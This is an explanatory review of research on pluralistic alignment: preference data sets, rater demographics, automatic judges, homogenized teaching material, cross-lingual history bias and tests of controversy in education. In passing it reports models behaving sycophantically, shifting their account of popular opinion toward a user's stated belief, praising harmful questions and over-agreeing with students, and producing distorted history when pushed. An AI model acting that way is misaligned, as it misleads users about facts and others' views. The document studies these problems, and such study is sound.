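Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a preference data set from the same five countries as the survey. For each conversation's opening prompt, raters chose among three answers that a model wrote together and one ordinary Llama answer.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
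| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473, from two countries | 2,215, from five countries |

When ten people rate the same prompt, researchers can see whether they split 5/5 or 9/1, which is information that the calibrated reward functions of Halpern and colleagues require. Researchers can also see which preferences go together if each person rates many prompts. Raters explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. These explanations are useful because someone who picks the reply about faith may share the belief or may just find the reply warmer, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone.

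### Does it matter more who rates or how the ratings are used?

Recruiting a varied group of raters is expensive, so it helps to know how much the group affects the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared the effect of the rater group with the effects of choices a developer makes later. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so raters saw many bad ones.

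Raters of the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time, and some of the differences were linked to gender, politics and race. In a regression, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. These differences in odds probably sound larger than they are. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a certain point on the toxicity scale, 18% lower odds give a man a 45% chance.

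Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. The table shows the difference between the average effects of the two options, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Options compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from women or from men | Toxicity | 0.035 |
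| Ratings from liberals or from conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Ratings from White or from Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept or only the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

On toxicity, the choice between men's and women's ratings mattered slightly less than the rating scale, less than half as much as how disagreement among raters was handled, and a quarter as much as the training method. On emotional awareness, the effects of rater group were nearly as large as that of the training method. A developer who recruits raters carefully but keeps only majority votes could therefore lose more than the recruitment gained, at least on toxicity.

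How raters' disagreements were handled affected how much toxicity fell. Compared with the original models, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229. Majority voting reduced it by 0.158, using one rater's opinion by 0.146, and keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed by 0.039. The last reduction was small partly because requiring unanimity would leave only about 15% of the answers. But averaging worked much better than using a single rater, even though both leave one rating per answer. How strongly people disagree seems to be useful information that majority voting discards.

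Lower toxicity doesn't make a model pluralistic, and Ali and colleagues' results can't show whether the trained models kept a range of views, because they drew only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable words. The results also don't prove that one group gives better feedback than another. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it, probably because generous raters approve of answers that stricter raters would mark down. The automatic judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so a high score means that an answer fits those experts' standard, which other people may not share. Group effects might also be larger for disagreements about abortion or religion than for disagreements about toxicity.

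### Asking people whether an answer represents them

People can also judge finished answers. In OvertonBench, the benchmark Poole-Dayan and colleagues built from participants' votes, each person read eight models' answers to a question and rated how far their own perspective "is represented in this response". The 60 questions came from PRISM and a study of political slant.

No model averaged above 0.41. For comparison, covering exactly one view per question would score 0.17. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models covered it raises the score only to 0.69, so using several companies' models together would still leave out almost a third of the views. When each view counts in proportion to its supporters, seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for always satisfying the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are hard to satisfy because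 their members don't all react to an answer the same way.

The smallest groups have very few raters. The study's 1,208 participants each answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. If 5% of them hold a view, three people's ratings decide whether a model has covered it. The overall scores average out much of this noise, but a result for one small group on one question means little.

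An answer can also be neutral without being representative. Among seven models that appear in both studies, those that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to rule out chance, but the pattern is plausible, because a bland answer can avoid favouring anyone by leaving out everyone's arguments. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) therefore defines neutrality by approval from people on opposing sides. It also groups people by their position on the issue, not only by party.

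The choice of test questions can also make a model look better than it is. *PLURAL* (2026), a data set for aligning models with national values, includes a test in which 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged the answers of models trained on the data to be more representative of their national values. But the researchers had picked the 36 prompts on which an automatic score found the largest gap between the two models. The result suggests that the training helped, but the average gain on ordinary prompts is probably smaller. People asked what represents their country, rather than themselves, may also reward a familiar stereotype of it.

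Other benchmarks use opinions people have already written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduced PLURALEVAL, which checks a model's answers against the opinions in 1,200 Reddit threads about economics, politics and personal disputes. This avoids paying raters for every new model, but Reddit's users are disproportionately male and aren't representative of any country's population.

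PLURALEVAL also tests whether models can identify which opinions are popular. GPT-4.1 picked the more upvoted of two opinions about personal disputes 77.4% of the time, which fell to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's own belief. Sycophancy can therefore distort a model's account of what other people think, as well as the range of views it presents.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines the clear structure of Kialo, a website where people arrange arguments for and against a claim, with the ordinary language of Reddit. It matches 762 opinions on 100 topics with Reddit comments, and ChatGPT expands each opinion into five arguments, for a total of 3,810. The different versions let researchers test whether a model recognises the same view in different words. Because ChatGPT partly wrote the arguments, people who hold these opinions would still need to check that the arguments represent them faithfully.

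### How far automatic judges agree with people

Nearly all of these studies replace some human judgements with a language model's. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge.

| Study | What the judge decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of two answers fits a given value better | 80% to 91% on the survey's answers, 78% to 86% on PRISM's |
| Ali and colleagues | How toxic or emotionally aware an answer is | 85% |
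| PLURALEVAL | Whether an answer contains a given opinion | 80% of 100 pairs |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | How well a given person will feel represented | Correlation of 0.66; average error of 0.66 on a five-point scale |

PLURALEVAL's judge was mostly too lenient, accepting opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect comparisons, because the judge is lenient towards every model. That holds only if all models benefit equally, but a model that writes long, general answers could gain more than one that states positions precisely. The researchers haven't tested whether people perceive high-scoring answers as more pluralistic because, they say, a rater would first have to know every view in the discussion, which is hard to arrange.

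Predicting a person's reaction is harder than classifying a text. For OvertonBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a participant's written opinion and their ratings of other models' answers, and predicted their rating of a new answer. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings without reading the new answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automatic scores for whole models, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight models kept their human scores in every comparison. When all eight are ranked by their automatic scores, the correlation with the human ranking is about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the automatic judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores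 were also close together, so a second group of people might have ranked the models differently.

The judge's ratings also depend on its instructions. Fu and colleagues found that OvertonBench's original prompt often favoured one-sided answers, because it asked whether the whole answer represented the user. They asked instead whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the user's. Their version is a better test of coverage, but an answer could also pass by mentioning the user's view in one sentence and dismissing it in the next. For now, automatic judges are useful for discarding weak candidates early, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend, but people should make the final comparison.

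### What demographic labels are good for

All of these projects describe their raters by characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity, which may predict opinions poorly. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44. Liberals disagreed with one another a great deal, and so did women. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite evidence that short descriptions of a person's values predict their ratings better than demographics do.

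Some people also dislike being represented by someone chosen to match their background. In a survey for *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), one respondent didn't care about a representative's background, "just whether they agree with my views", and called matching backgrounds a form of stereotyping. Another wanted to know how and why a representative reaches decisions. These are only two comments, but they describe real weaknesses of a panel matched on age and gender alone.

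Wu and Bodhwani reply that labels are useful for defining a population and checking who is missing from a sample, as long as nobody assumes that everyone in a group has the same view. A label can be useful in these ways even when it predicts individuals' views badly. Suppose 40% of rural residents and 10% of urban residents oppose a policy, and 30% of the population is rural. Guessing that a particular rural resident opposes the policy would be wrong 60% of the time. But a sample of only urban residents would show 10% opposition, when the true figure is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%.

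Checking a sample of raters for gaps only works for characteristics that the study records. Community Alignment's balanced subsets match the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but they may still have the wrong mix of religions or political views. Recruitment also depends on who is available. The human test in *PLURAL* was meant to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the recruitment platform had too few participants there. Ali and colleagues had too few conservatives and older people.

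In a study of worldviews, it makes sense to record raters' religion and politics and to ask them a few questions about their beliefs. Researchers can then use the demographic labels to check who is missing, and group the raters by their stated beliefs and votes.

A representative sample, with raters in the same proportions as the population, suits distributional pluralism. It may not suit Overton pluralism, which needs enough people from every group to judge whether an answer covers their view. A religious community that makes up 0.5% of a country would have about six members in a representative sample of 1,200, and most questions in a study like OvertonBench would go to none of them. A developer who wants to represent that community has to oversample it, then give its members less weight when estimating how common each view is.

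## Education: studies of teaching material and contested history

Material that teachers have written can also serve as a human reference. Researchers can collect teachers' exercises and comments, have models write their own, and check whether the models' versions are as varied as the teachers'. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems and comments on pupils' essays in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*.

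### Mathematics problems and essay comments

The human-written material was 1,477 problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a free school curriculum, and 3,021 comments by 61 American teachers on 448 essays. Six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, received matching information: a description of the unit for each problem, and the assignment and full essay for each set of comments.

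Tan and colleagues compared the wording of the texts by counting the short runs of words they shared. To compare meaning, they used a separate model that turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. To compare the kinds of task, they had Claude Sonnet 5 sort the problems into nine types, such as computing a value, drawing a graph, or explaining the mistake in someone's reasoning. Claude also sorted the comments by what they asked the pupil to do and how they were phrased. Human labels matched Claude's 88% to 96% of the time in a check of 100 problems and 100 comments.

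With a plain prompt, the models' texts were 78% more similar to each other in wording than the human texts were, and 51% more similar in meaning. They also used fewer kinds of task. The table shows the largest differences (a comment can count in more than one row).

| Material | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix, such as a spelling | 48% | 73% |
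| Comments that ask for more detail or explanation | 18% | 28% |
| Comments that supply the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Comments that tell the pupil to do something | 47% | 73% |

In every row, the models overused something already common in the human material. In 96% of the models' problems, pupils had to compute a value or construct something such as a graph or an equation. Examining someone's reasoning and connecting two representations of the same thing each made up less than 1%.

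Asking the models for variety made their problems more varied in wording than in kinds of task. Tan and colleagues tried two such prompts, including the negatively correlated sampling that Zhang and colleagues used for values. When names and numbers were masked, the problems Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote with that prompt were as varied as the human ones in both wording and meaning. But across the models, such prompts only reduced the share of computation problems from 81% to 64%, and the rarest kinds of task stayed about as rare. Some of the added variety in wording came from using different numbers.

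The human material is a narrow standard, since half of its problems were computations and all came from one curriculum. The quality check may have narrowed it further. Before measuring variety, the researchers had three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge every text, and removed the texts that failed. GPT-5.2's comments passed every time, while the teachers' comments passed about 90% of the time on each criterion. Some of the teachers' comments were unusable, but the judges also rejected friendly remarks and short, legitimate corrections. A developer who cleans a data set with such judges may lose some of its least typical human writing.

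### What fine-tuning on teachers' work changed

Tan and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the human material. They used about half of the mathematics units and writing assignments for training and tested the models on the rest. In SFT, the target was a human-written problem or comment. In DPO, the human text was the preferred answer and a model's text was the rejected one.

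On average, SFT reduced the overlap in wording by 13% and the similarity in meaning by 21%, and DPO reduced them by 11% and 16%. Yet computation and construction still made up 96% of the problems.

The DPO pairs help to explain this. If 49% of human problems and 81% of model problems ask for a computation, both problems in a random pair do about 0.49 × 0.81 = 40% of the time. Such pairs cannot teach the model to choose between computation and other tasks. The remaining pairs often differ in task, but they also differ in style, which is easier to learn. For the essay comments, Tan and colleagues report that the DPO loss collapsed almost at once because the model could tell the two sides of a pair apart by style. Bhatia and colleagues give a similar explanation for why ordinary preference data hardly changed models' opinions.

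That explanation doesn't cover SFT, which should move a model towards the 49% in its data. The mathematics models may not have been trained enough. Training on half of the problems for two passes, in batches of 32, takes about 46 updates, and the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) was one twentieth of the rate for comments. At the higher rate, SFT did change the mix of comments, and even overshot the training data. 41.5% of the trained models' comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments in that data. Tan and colleagues say they trained the mathematics models until convergence, but a longer run at a higher rate would be a fairer test of whether SFT can widen the range of tasks.

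Training also made some of the output worse. After SFT, the share of accurate comments fell from 88% to 75% for Llama and from 82% to 75% for Qwen. After DPO, only 76% of Llama's mathematics problems could be solved, down from 93%. The comments relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models copied how teachers write without the judgement behind it.

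The data may have made this hard to avoid. One teacher reminded a pupil of a paragraph formula "we studied in class", and a model trained to imitate such comments may refer to lessons that never took place. Recording the teacher's reason for each comment, and the lesson it refers to, would give the model more to learn from.

### Variety of teaching and variety of worldview

None of this measures worldviews. Calculating a sale price and explaining why a method fails require different kinds of thinking, but neither involves anything a Catholic and an atheist would dispute. Varied teaching can still present a single worldview. For example, a history tutor could ask for a timeline, a labelled diagram and an essay on the invention of radio, and credit Guglielmo Marconi alone in all three.

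The study suggests that developers of teaching models should label their data by kind of task and check the balance directly, because a score for variety in wording or meaning can be high even when most of the tasks are the same. The study offers only an analogy for worldviews, but a similar check makes sense, and it requires someone to label which view each answer presents. The two answers in a preference pair should match in style and length and differ in the views they cover.

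Some feedback comments involve both teaching method and worldview. One example in the study's coding guide asks a pupil what a critic might say in response to an argument. Comments that ask pupils to judge their own claims, like this one, were rarer in the models' feedback than in the teachers'. A model used as a tutor could therefore describe several views fairly when asked but seldom prompt pupils to consider views other than their own.

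### Who invented the radio

Differences of outlook are hard to avoid in teaching history. Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while Italians credit Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 such disputes in twelve languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others offered two names. Each model answered every question five times, producing about 75,900 answers. A language model recorded which claimants each answer named and whether the answer presented the credit as disputed.

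The models usually acknowledged a dispute, and only 4.6% of answers presented a single inventor as settled fact. But the language of the question affected which people the answers mentioned.

| Claimant | Language linked to the claim | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
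| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

The Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer, whatever the language, but Santos-Dumont appeared more often when the question was in Portuguese. An English-speaking pupil would therefore hear less about the rival claims than a Portuguese-speaking one. Longer answers don't explain the effect, since answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average.

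Answers to open questions presented a single inventor as settled 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the question already contained two names. Pupils are more likely to ask open questions, so a test that supplies the rival names will overstate how well a model does in class.

The answers here differ mostly in selection and interpretation. Historians can establish what Popov and Marconi each built and when, but which achievement counts as inventing the radio depends on how invention is defined. Guey and colleagues observe that the models had learned all the rival claims and mentioned different ones in different languages. In the terms used for Overton pluralism, the study measures coverage but not validity, because it records whether an answer names a claimant without assessing the claim. An answer could therefore score well by naming every claimant, even if it taught little because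 it didn't explain what each had done.

The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian. Either way, a developer could present the same claimants and evidence in every language of the fine-tuning data, then ask the trained model each question in all of those languages.

### Romanian history in four languages

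*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) used more sensitive material. It presented 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. For each statement, the models answered yes or no, rated their agreement from 1 to 10, and wrote a short essay on whether it was accurate.

One statement was that Transylvania, which Romania and Hungary have long disputed, had a predominantly Romanian population in 1918. Cocu and colleagues compared the answers in each language with the most common answer across all models and languages. Agreement in Hungarian was only 0.38, which would correspond to five of the 13 models. But answers agreed almost perfectly across languages that the Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania.

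The list mixes facts with judgements. Records can establish the makeup of Transylvania's population, although people may disagree about how large a majority counts as "predominantly". Records cannot settle another statement, that the Treaty of Trianon, signed in 1920, was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population. The researchers consulted a medieval historian and describe all 14 statements as questions that can ultimately be answered, which seems too confident for the one about the treaty.

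The models had to answer yes or no to both kinds of statement, and the instructions ruled out "It depends". Across four identical runs, models gave the same answer every time in only 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the language, so some of the apparent national differences may be due to chance. Translation could explain others, since a word such as "irrefutable" can be stronger in one language than in another. The study is good evidence that a model tested only in English needs testing again in the language of the classroom, but weaker evidence about what any model treats as true.

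### Softened and invented history

Some accounts of the past are too distorted to be reasonable alternatives. In 1957 a tank of waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. The authorities said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. They wrote eleven requests about each event, asking for texts such as a textbook chapter, a museum label or a social media post, and gave them to five small or medium-sized models.

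Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account. When the request was neutral, the failure rate ranged from 10.6% for Grok 3 mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. Few of the failed responses endorsed the distorted account outright. More often they left out or softened the worst facts, for instance by calling a state-organised famine "agricultural difficulties", or treated both accounts as equally credible. Textbook chapters were among the most accurate formats, while museum labels and social media posts were among the least accurate.

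These differences are mainly about facts, but the failures don't all have the same cause. One request for a museum label mentioned only a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The response invented a burst dam that had killed hundreds of people, rather than repeating the Soviet account. The failure rate was 38% for events in Guinea and 11% for those in Germany, which may also reflect how much the models had read about each country. A developer would need reliable documents to help with missing knowledge, and examples that state the harm plainly to help with softened accounts.

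Ortu and colleagues also wrote requests that pushed for the distorted account, such as by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". Failure rates rose to between 81% and 97%. These requests asked the model to present distorted accounts as true, which is one way steerable pluralism can go wrong. A model can report what Soviet officials said about the explosion, or describe creationism, without endorsing either. Fine-tuning examples could preserve the difference between reporting and endorsing by attributing each account to the people who gave it.

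No professional historians helped build the data set. The human check covered 30 responses, on which the judges matched the majority of five raters 86% of the time. Some of the "revisionist" entries also contain value judgements. For example, the entry on Japanese textbooks includes the nationalist argument that schools should promote patriotism and shield children from self-critical history. A tutor should be able to explain that argument while stating what happened in Nanjing.

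Across the three studies, many questions contain both a part that evidence can settle and a part that it can't.

| Topic | What evidence can establish | What people can reasonably dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The invention of radio | What Popov and Marconi built, and when | Which achievement counts as the invention |
| Transylvania in 1918 | How many Romanians and Hungarians lived there | Whether the majority was large enough to be "predominant" |
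| The Treaty of Trianon | Its terms and what followed from them | Whether it was unjust |
| Japanese textbooks | What happened in Nanjing, and what the books left out | How far history lessons should encourage patriotism |
| The Kyshtym explosion | That a waste tank exploded and contaminated villages | How to divide the blame for the secrecy |

A training answer can give one account of the facts and several judgements of them. If a whole topic has a single label, "contested" or "settled", the model will probably learn to treat either the facts or the judgements wrongly.

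### What developers disclose about tutors' training data

Google has described the data behind LearnLM, its family of teaching models, in some detail. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) lists five sets of fine-tuning data:

- conversations between paid human tutors and learners
- conversations in which models played both parts
- school mathematics problems rewritten as dialogues
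- a small number of "golden" conversations that teachers helped to write
- examples of safe replies

The best version left out the human tutoring conversations, which were uneven in quality and often unlike what Google wanted from an AI tutor. It gave extra weight to the golden conversations.

Google's rules for the tutor included "neutrality of viewpoint", which Google considers especially important in history and politics. The tutor should attribute an opinion precisely, for instance to a moment in the lesson's video, rather than repeat it as fact. Google chose the safety examples to cover its rules broadly, so some of them presumably deal with viewpoint, but the two problems its report covers in detail are misplaced praise and pretending to be human. Neutrality also doesn't require presenting a range of views. A tutor can stay neutral by changing the subject, and a pupil who asks about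 the causes of a war will then not learn why historians disagree.

Many training examples welcomed pupils' questions, and early versions of the model learned to praise harmful questions too, sometimes just before declining to answer. The first version did this in 73% of test cases and the last in 2%, after Google filtered the data and added safety examples. A tutor trained to be encouraging could similarly praise a false claim about history, so the data should include friendly replies that disagree.

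Google changed its method for the next version after schools, teachers and companies said that good tutoring varies with age, subject, culture and educational philosophy. *LearnLM* (2024) concludes that teachers or developers should specify the behaviour they want, so each SFT conversation now opens with an instruction describing the teaching method it uses. Vague instructions were counterproductive, because a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the reply. For the preference data, raters judged how well each answer followed its instruction. Reinforcement learning on these judgements improved instruction-following much more than SFT did.

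This applies steerable pluralism to teaching methods. The economics experiments suggested a similar format for opinions, in which each example names the perspective it takes. Google's results concern instructions about teaching, so whether the format works as well for beliefs still needs to be tested.

Other developers rely more on real lessons. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on data from more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring. Such data probably gives a more accurate picture of how pupils get confused than invented dialogues do. But readers can't tell from the number of hours whether the tutors differed in outlook, or how often they discussed disputed topics.

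### Models with a declared outlook

A developer can also state openly what outlook its model is meant to have. *Tailoring Chatbots for Higher Education* (Kortemeyer, 2024) describes the Swiss AI Initiative, a project of Swiss universities that aims to build models "aligned with Swiss values" using regional data. In September 2024 the project was developing an educational model, with a first version based on Meta's Llama 3.1.

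Declaring an outlook helps schools and parents know what they are choosing, but "Swiss values" could mean several things. It could mean rules that Swiss institutions share, such as respect for copyright, which the project also lists among its principles. It could also mean the opinions of the Swiss public, who disagree about religion and immigration. The declaration is useful for judging the training data only once the developer says which meaning it intends. Similarly, the developer of a model for Catholic or Islamic schools would have to decide whether to represent official teaching, the range of believers' views, or both.

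For most university courses, Kortemeyer recommends leaving the model unchanged and supplying relevant passages from course documents with each question. ETH Zurich set up one chatbot per course in this way, usually with ten to twenty documents. Teachers can inspect and replace these documents much more easily than opinions a model has learned in training. But in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiments, one-sided documents sometimes reversed a model's position, so a course chatbot may give one-sided answers if its documents are one-sided.

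### Three moral outlooks in one discussion

A teacher can assign different views to different speakers instead of putting them all into one answer. In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 45 science and engineering students discussed a contact lens that records what its wearer sees. Each group had three students, along with three AI participants and an AI moderator that ran on GPT-4o. One AI participant spoke for care ethics, which emphasises relationships and people at risk of being left out, and another for deontological ethics, which emphasises duties and principles. The third took a pragmatic approach that favoured workable solutions.

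The researchers created the outlooks with prompts, but what they learned also applies to fine-tuning. Telling the model to "adopt a deontological perspective" produced vague replies, so they had to add a background, a writing style and a list of priorities for each participant. They then wrote down three ideas that each participant should raise at every stage, and tested whether it did. This is a simple way to check coverage of a perspective that has no survey data.

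After an hour's discussion, the students rated themselves much higher at noticing ethical issues and thinking through consequences. The study had no comparison group, so discussion among humans alone might have raised the ratings as much. Some students, though, described a specific effect of the AI participants. One kept wondering whether the care ethicist would be satisfied with a proposed solution. Another said a welfare student might have felt discouraged in a room full of engineers, whereas the AI kept raising the minority view.

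The students also complained that the discussion sacrificed depth for breadth. One found the format suitable for a variety of ideas but said "it was difficult to explore them in depth". Another said it offered opinions without the reasoning behind them. The system's design was partly responsible, because it favored new ideas and left little room to defend them. It limited AI messages to 150 characters, told the AI participants to suggest ideas that nobody had raised yet, and usually allowed one answer per question.

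The AI participants were also too agreeable. They tended to accept whatever students said unless it was plainly wrong or dismissed ethics altogether, so their outlooks became less useful as the discussion went on. Students rated their human classmates higher than all three AI participants for contribution, diversity and influence. Shorter lists of views might work better for teaching, as long as each view comes with its reasons and a reply to the strongest objection. The training data would then need multi-turn conversations in which a pupil challenges a view and the tutor explains how someone who holds it would answer, without conceding at the first objection.

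## Deciding which questions should get several views

Anyone who writes training data for a tutor needs a way to tell which questions deserve several answers. A tutor that keeps defending care ethics when a pupil objects may be teaching ethics well, but one that defends a 6,000-year-old earth in the same way is teaching geology badly.

Schools have faced this problem for much longer, and philosophers of education have proposed three tests for it. They distinguish *directive* teaching, in which a teacher wants pupils to accept a particular answer, from *nondirective* teaching, in which a teacher sets out several answers without favouring one. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) gives the usual rule that teachers should teach settled questions directively and controversial ones nondirectively.

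### Three tests of controversy

The *epistemic test* depends on evidence and argument. Robert Dearden proposed in 1981 that a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand's 2008 defence of this idea is the best known. Hand argues that education should above all make pupils able and willing to think rationally. A teacher works against that aim by treating a well-supported answer as one opinion among several, or by presenting a guess as knowledge.

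The main objection is that someone has to judge which views are reasonable, and people disagree about that too. The difficulty is greatest with moral questions, to which Hand also applies the test. In 2007 Hand argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is morally acceptable, because the arguments against it fail. A religious school that finds the arguments against homosexuality sound could apply the same test and reach a different result. *Revisited* (Hand, 2025) surveys the objections since 2008 and still defends the test. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) rejects two of Hand's arguments but also defends the test for beliefs that matter greatly to how people live.

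Under the *behavioural test*, a question is open if people disagree about it. Tes, a magazine for teachers, describes this as perhaps the most common approach. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide who is reasonable. A school can observe what people argue about, and its pupils will meet the same arguments when they are adults. But some people deny that the Holocaust happened, so under this test whether it happened is an open question. Requiring that a minimum share of the population disagree, say 10%, would exclude small groups of deniers. But it would also make evolution settled in one country and open in another, and a well-funded campaign could open any question by persuading enough people to reject the answer.

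Most measures of pluralism build in the behavioural test, because they take their target views from surveys and votes.

Under the *political test*, schools may teach an answer to a moral question as settled if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal citizenship and freedom of conscience, imply it. They should leave other moral questions open. The best argument for this test concerns the authority of state schools. Catholic, Muslim and atheist families all pay for these schools and send their children to them, so each family could fairly complain if a school promoted another family's morals. Users of a popular AI model could make a similar complaint, and they have no vote on how the company trains it.

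Critics point out that the political test ignores whether an answer is true. Under this test, teachers must treat a moral claim as open if public values don't imply it, even when the arguments for it are excellent. A related position, public reason liberalism, limits what schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when it tries to avoid them.

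Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions and takes a more pragmatic view. A developer can also be pragmatic and use different tests for different decisions about the data.

### The tests applied to five questions

| Question | Epistemic test | Behavioural test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans descend from earlier species? | Settled | Open where many people reject evolution | Public values imply no answer |
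| Are humans warming the climate? | Settled | Open where many people doubt it | Public values imply no answer |
| What climate policy should a country adopt? | Open, within limits set by evidence | Open | Open |
| What caused the First World War? | Open on how much each cause mattered | Open, mainly among historians | Public values imply no answer |
| Should abortion be legal? | Open if both sides have reasonable arguments | Open | Open, unless public values include a right that decides it |

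The tests diverge most clearly on evolution and global warming. The evidence settles both questions, but many people reject the answers. The political test doesn't help here, because equal citizenship implies nothing about whether species evolved or the planet is warming. Read literally, the test would leave both questions open, so its supporters usually apply it only to moral and political questions and rely on scientific evidence for the rest.

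The epistemic and political tests could give different answers about abortion. If a philosopher found a conclusive argument for one side, the epistemic test would require schools to teach its conclusion, but the political test would leave the question open until public values implied an answer. For now, most people who apply either test would probably treat abortion as open, but parts of the topic are settled, such as how a foetus develops and what a country's law permits.

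Climate policy also involves settled facts, such as the fact that burning more coal would not slow global warming. People can still reasonably disagree about whether to tax carbon or subsidise clean energy, and about how much today's poor should give up for future generations.

It matters who is disagreeing. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose account the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates disputes between experts and the public, such as the one over evolution, from disputes solely among experts, such as the one over the causes of the First World War. Historians know when each country mobilised in 1914, but they disagree about how much blame Germany deserves. Few other people argue about it now.

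This difference should affect how a tutor answers. On evolution, the tutor can state the answer and explain why many people reject it. On the war, a pupil may not know there is a dispute, so the tutor has to raise it.

### False balance in the news

Journalists have long tried to be fair by quoting both sides, even when one side has far more evidence. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, which was much closer to what climate scientists thought. Even if the reporters quoted everyone accurately, they may have misled readers about the state of the science.

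Newspapers have since improved. In *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 5,000 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in five English-speaking countries. About 90% represented the human role in climate change accurately. People can therefore unlearn false balance, but a base model has probably been trained on much of the older coverage too.

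Telling readers how many experts support each side may not stop false balance from misleading them. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They saw less difference between the claims that nearly all the economists accepted and the claims that divided them than participants who saw only the numbers.

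This is a problem for Sorensen and colleagues' suggestion that a model state how much support each answer has. If a response gives the right percentages and then a well-written paragraph for each side, readers may remember the paragraphs rather than the percentages. On a settled question, a better training response would explain the evidence for the accepted answer at length, then describe the minority view and why experts reject it. Tone also matters. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, accurate text in a credulous style made a model more credulous on other subjects.

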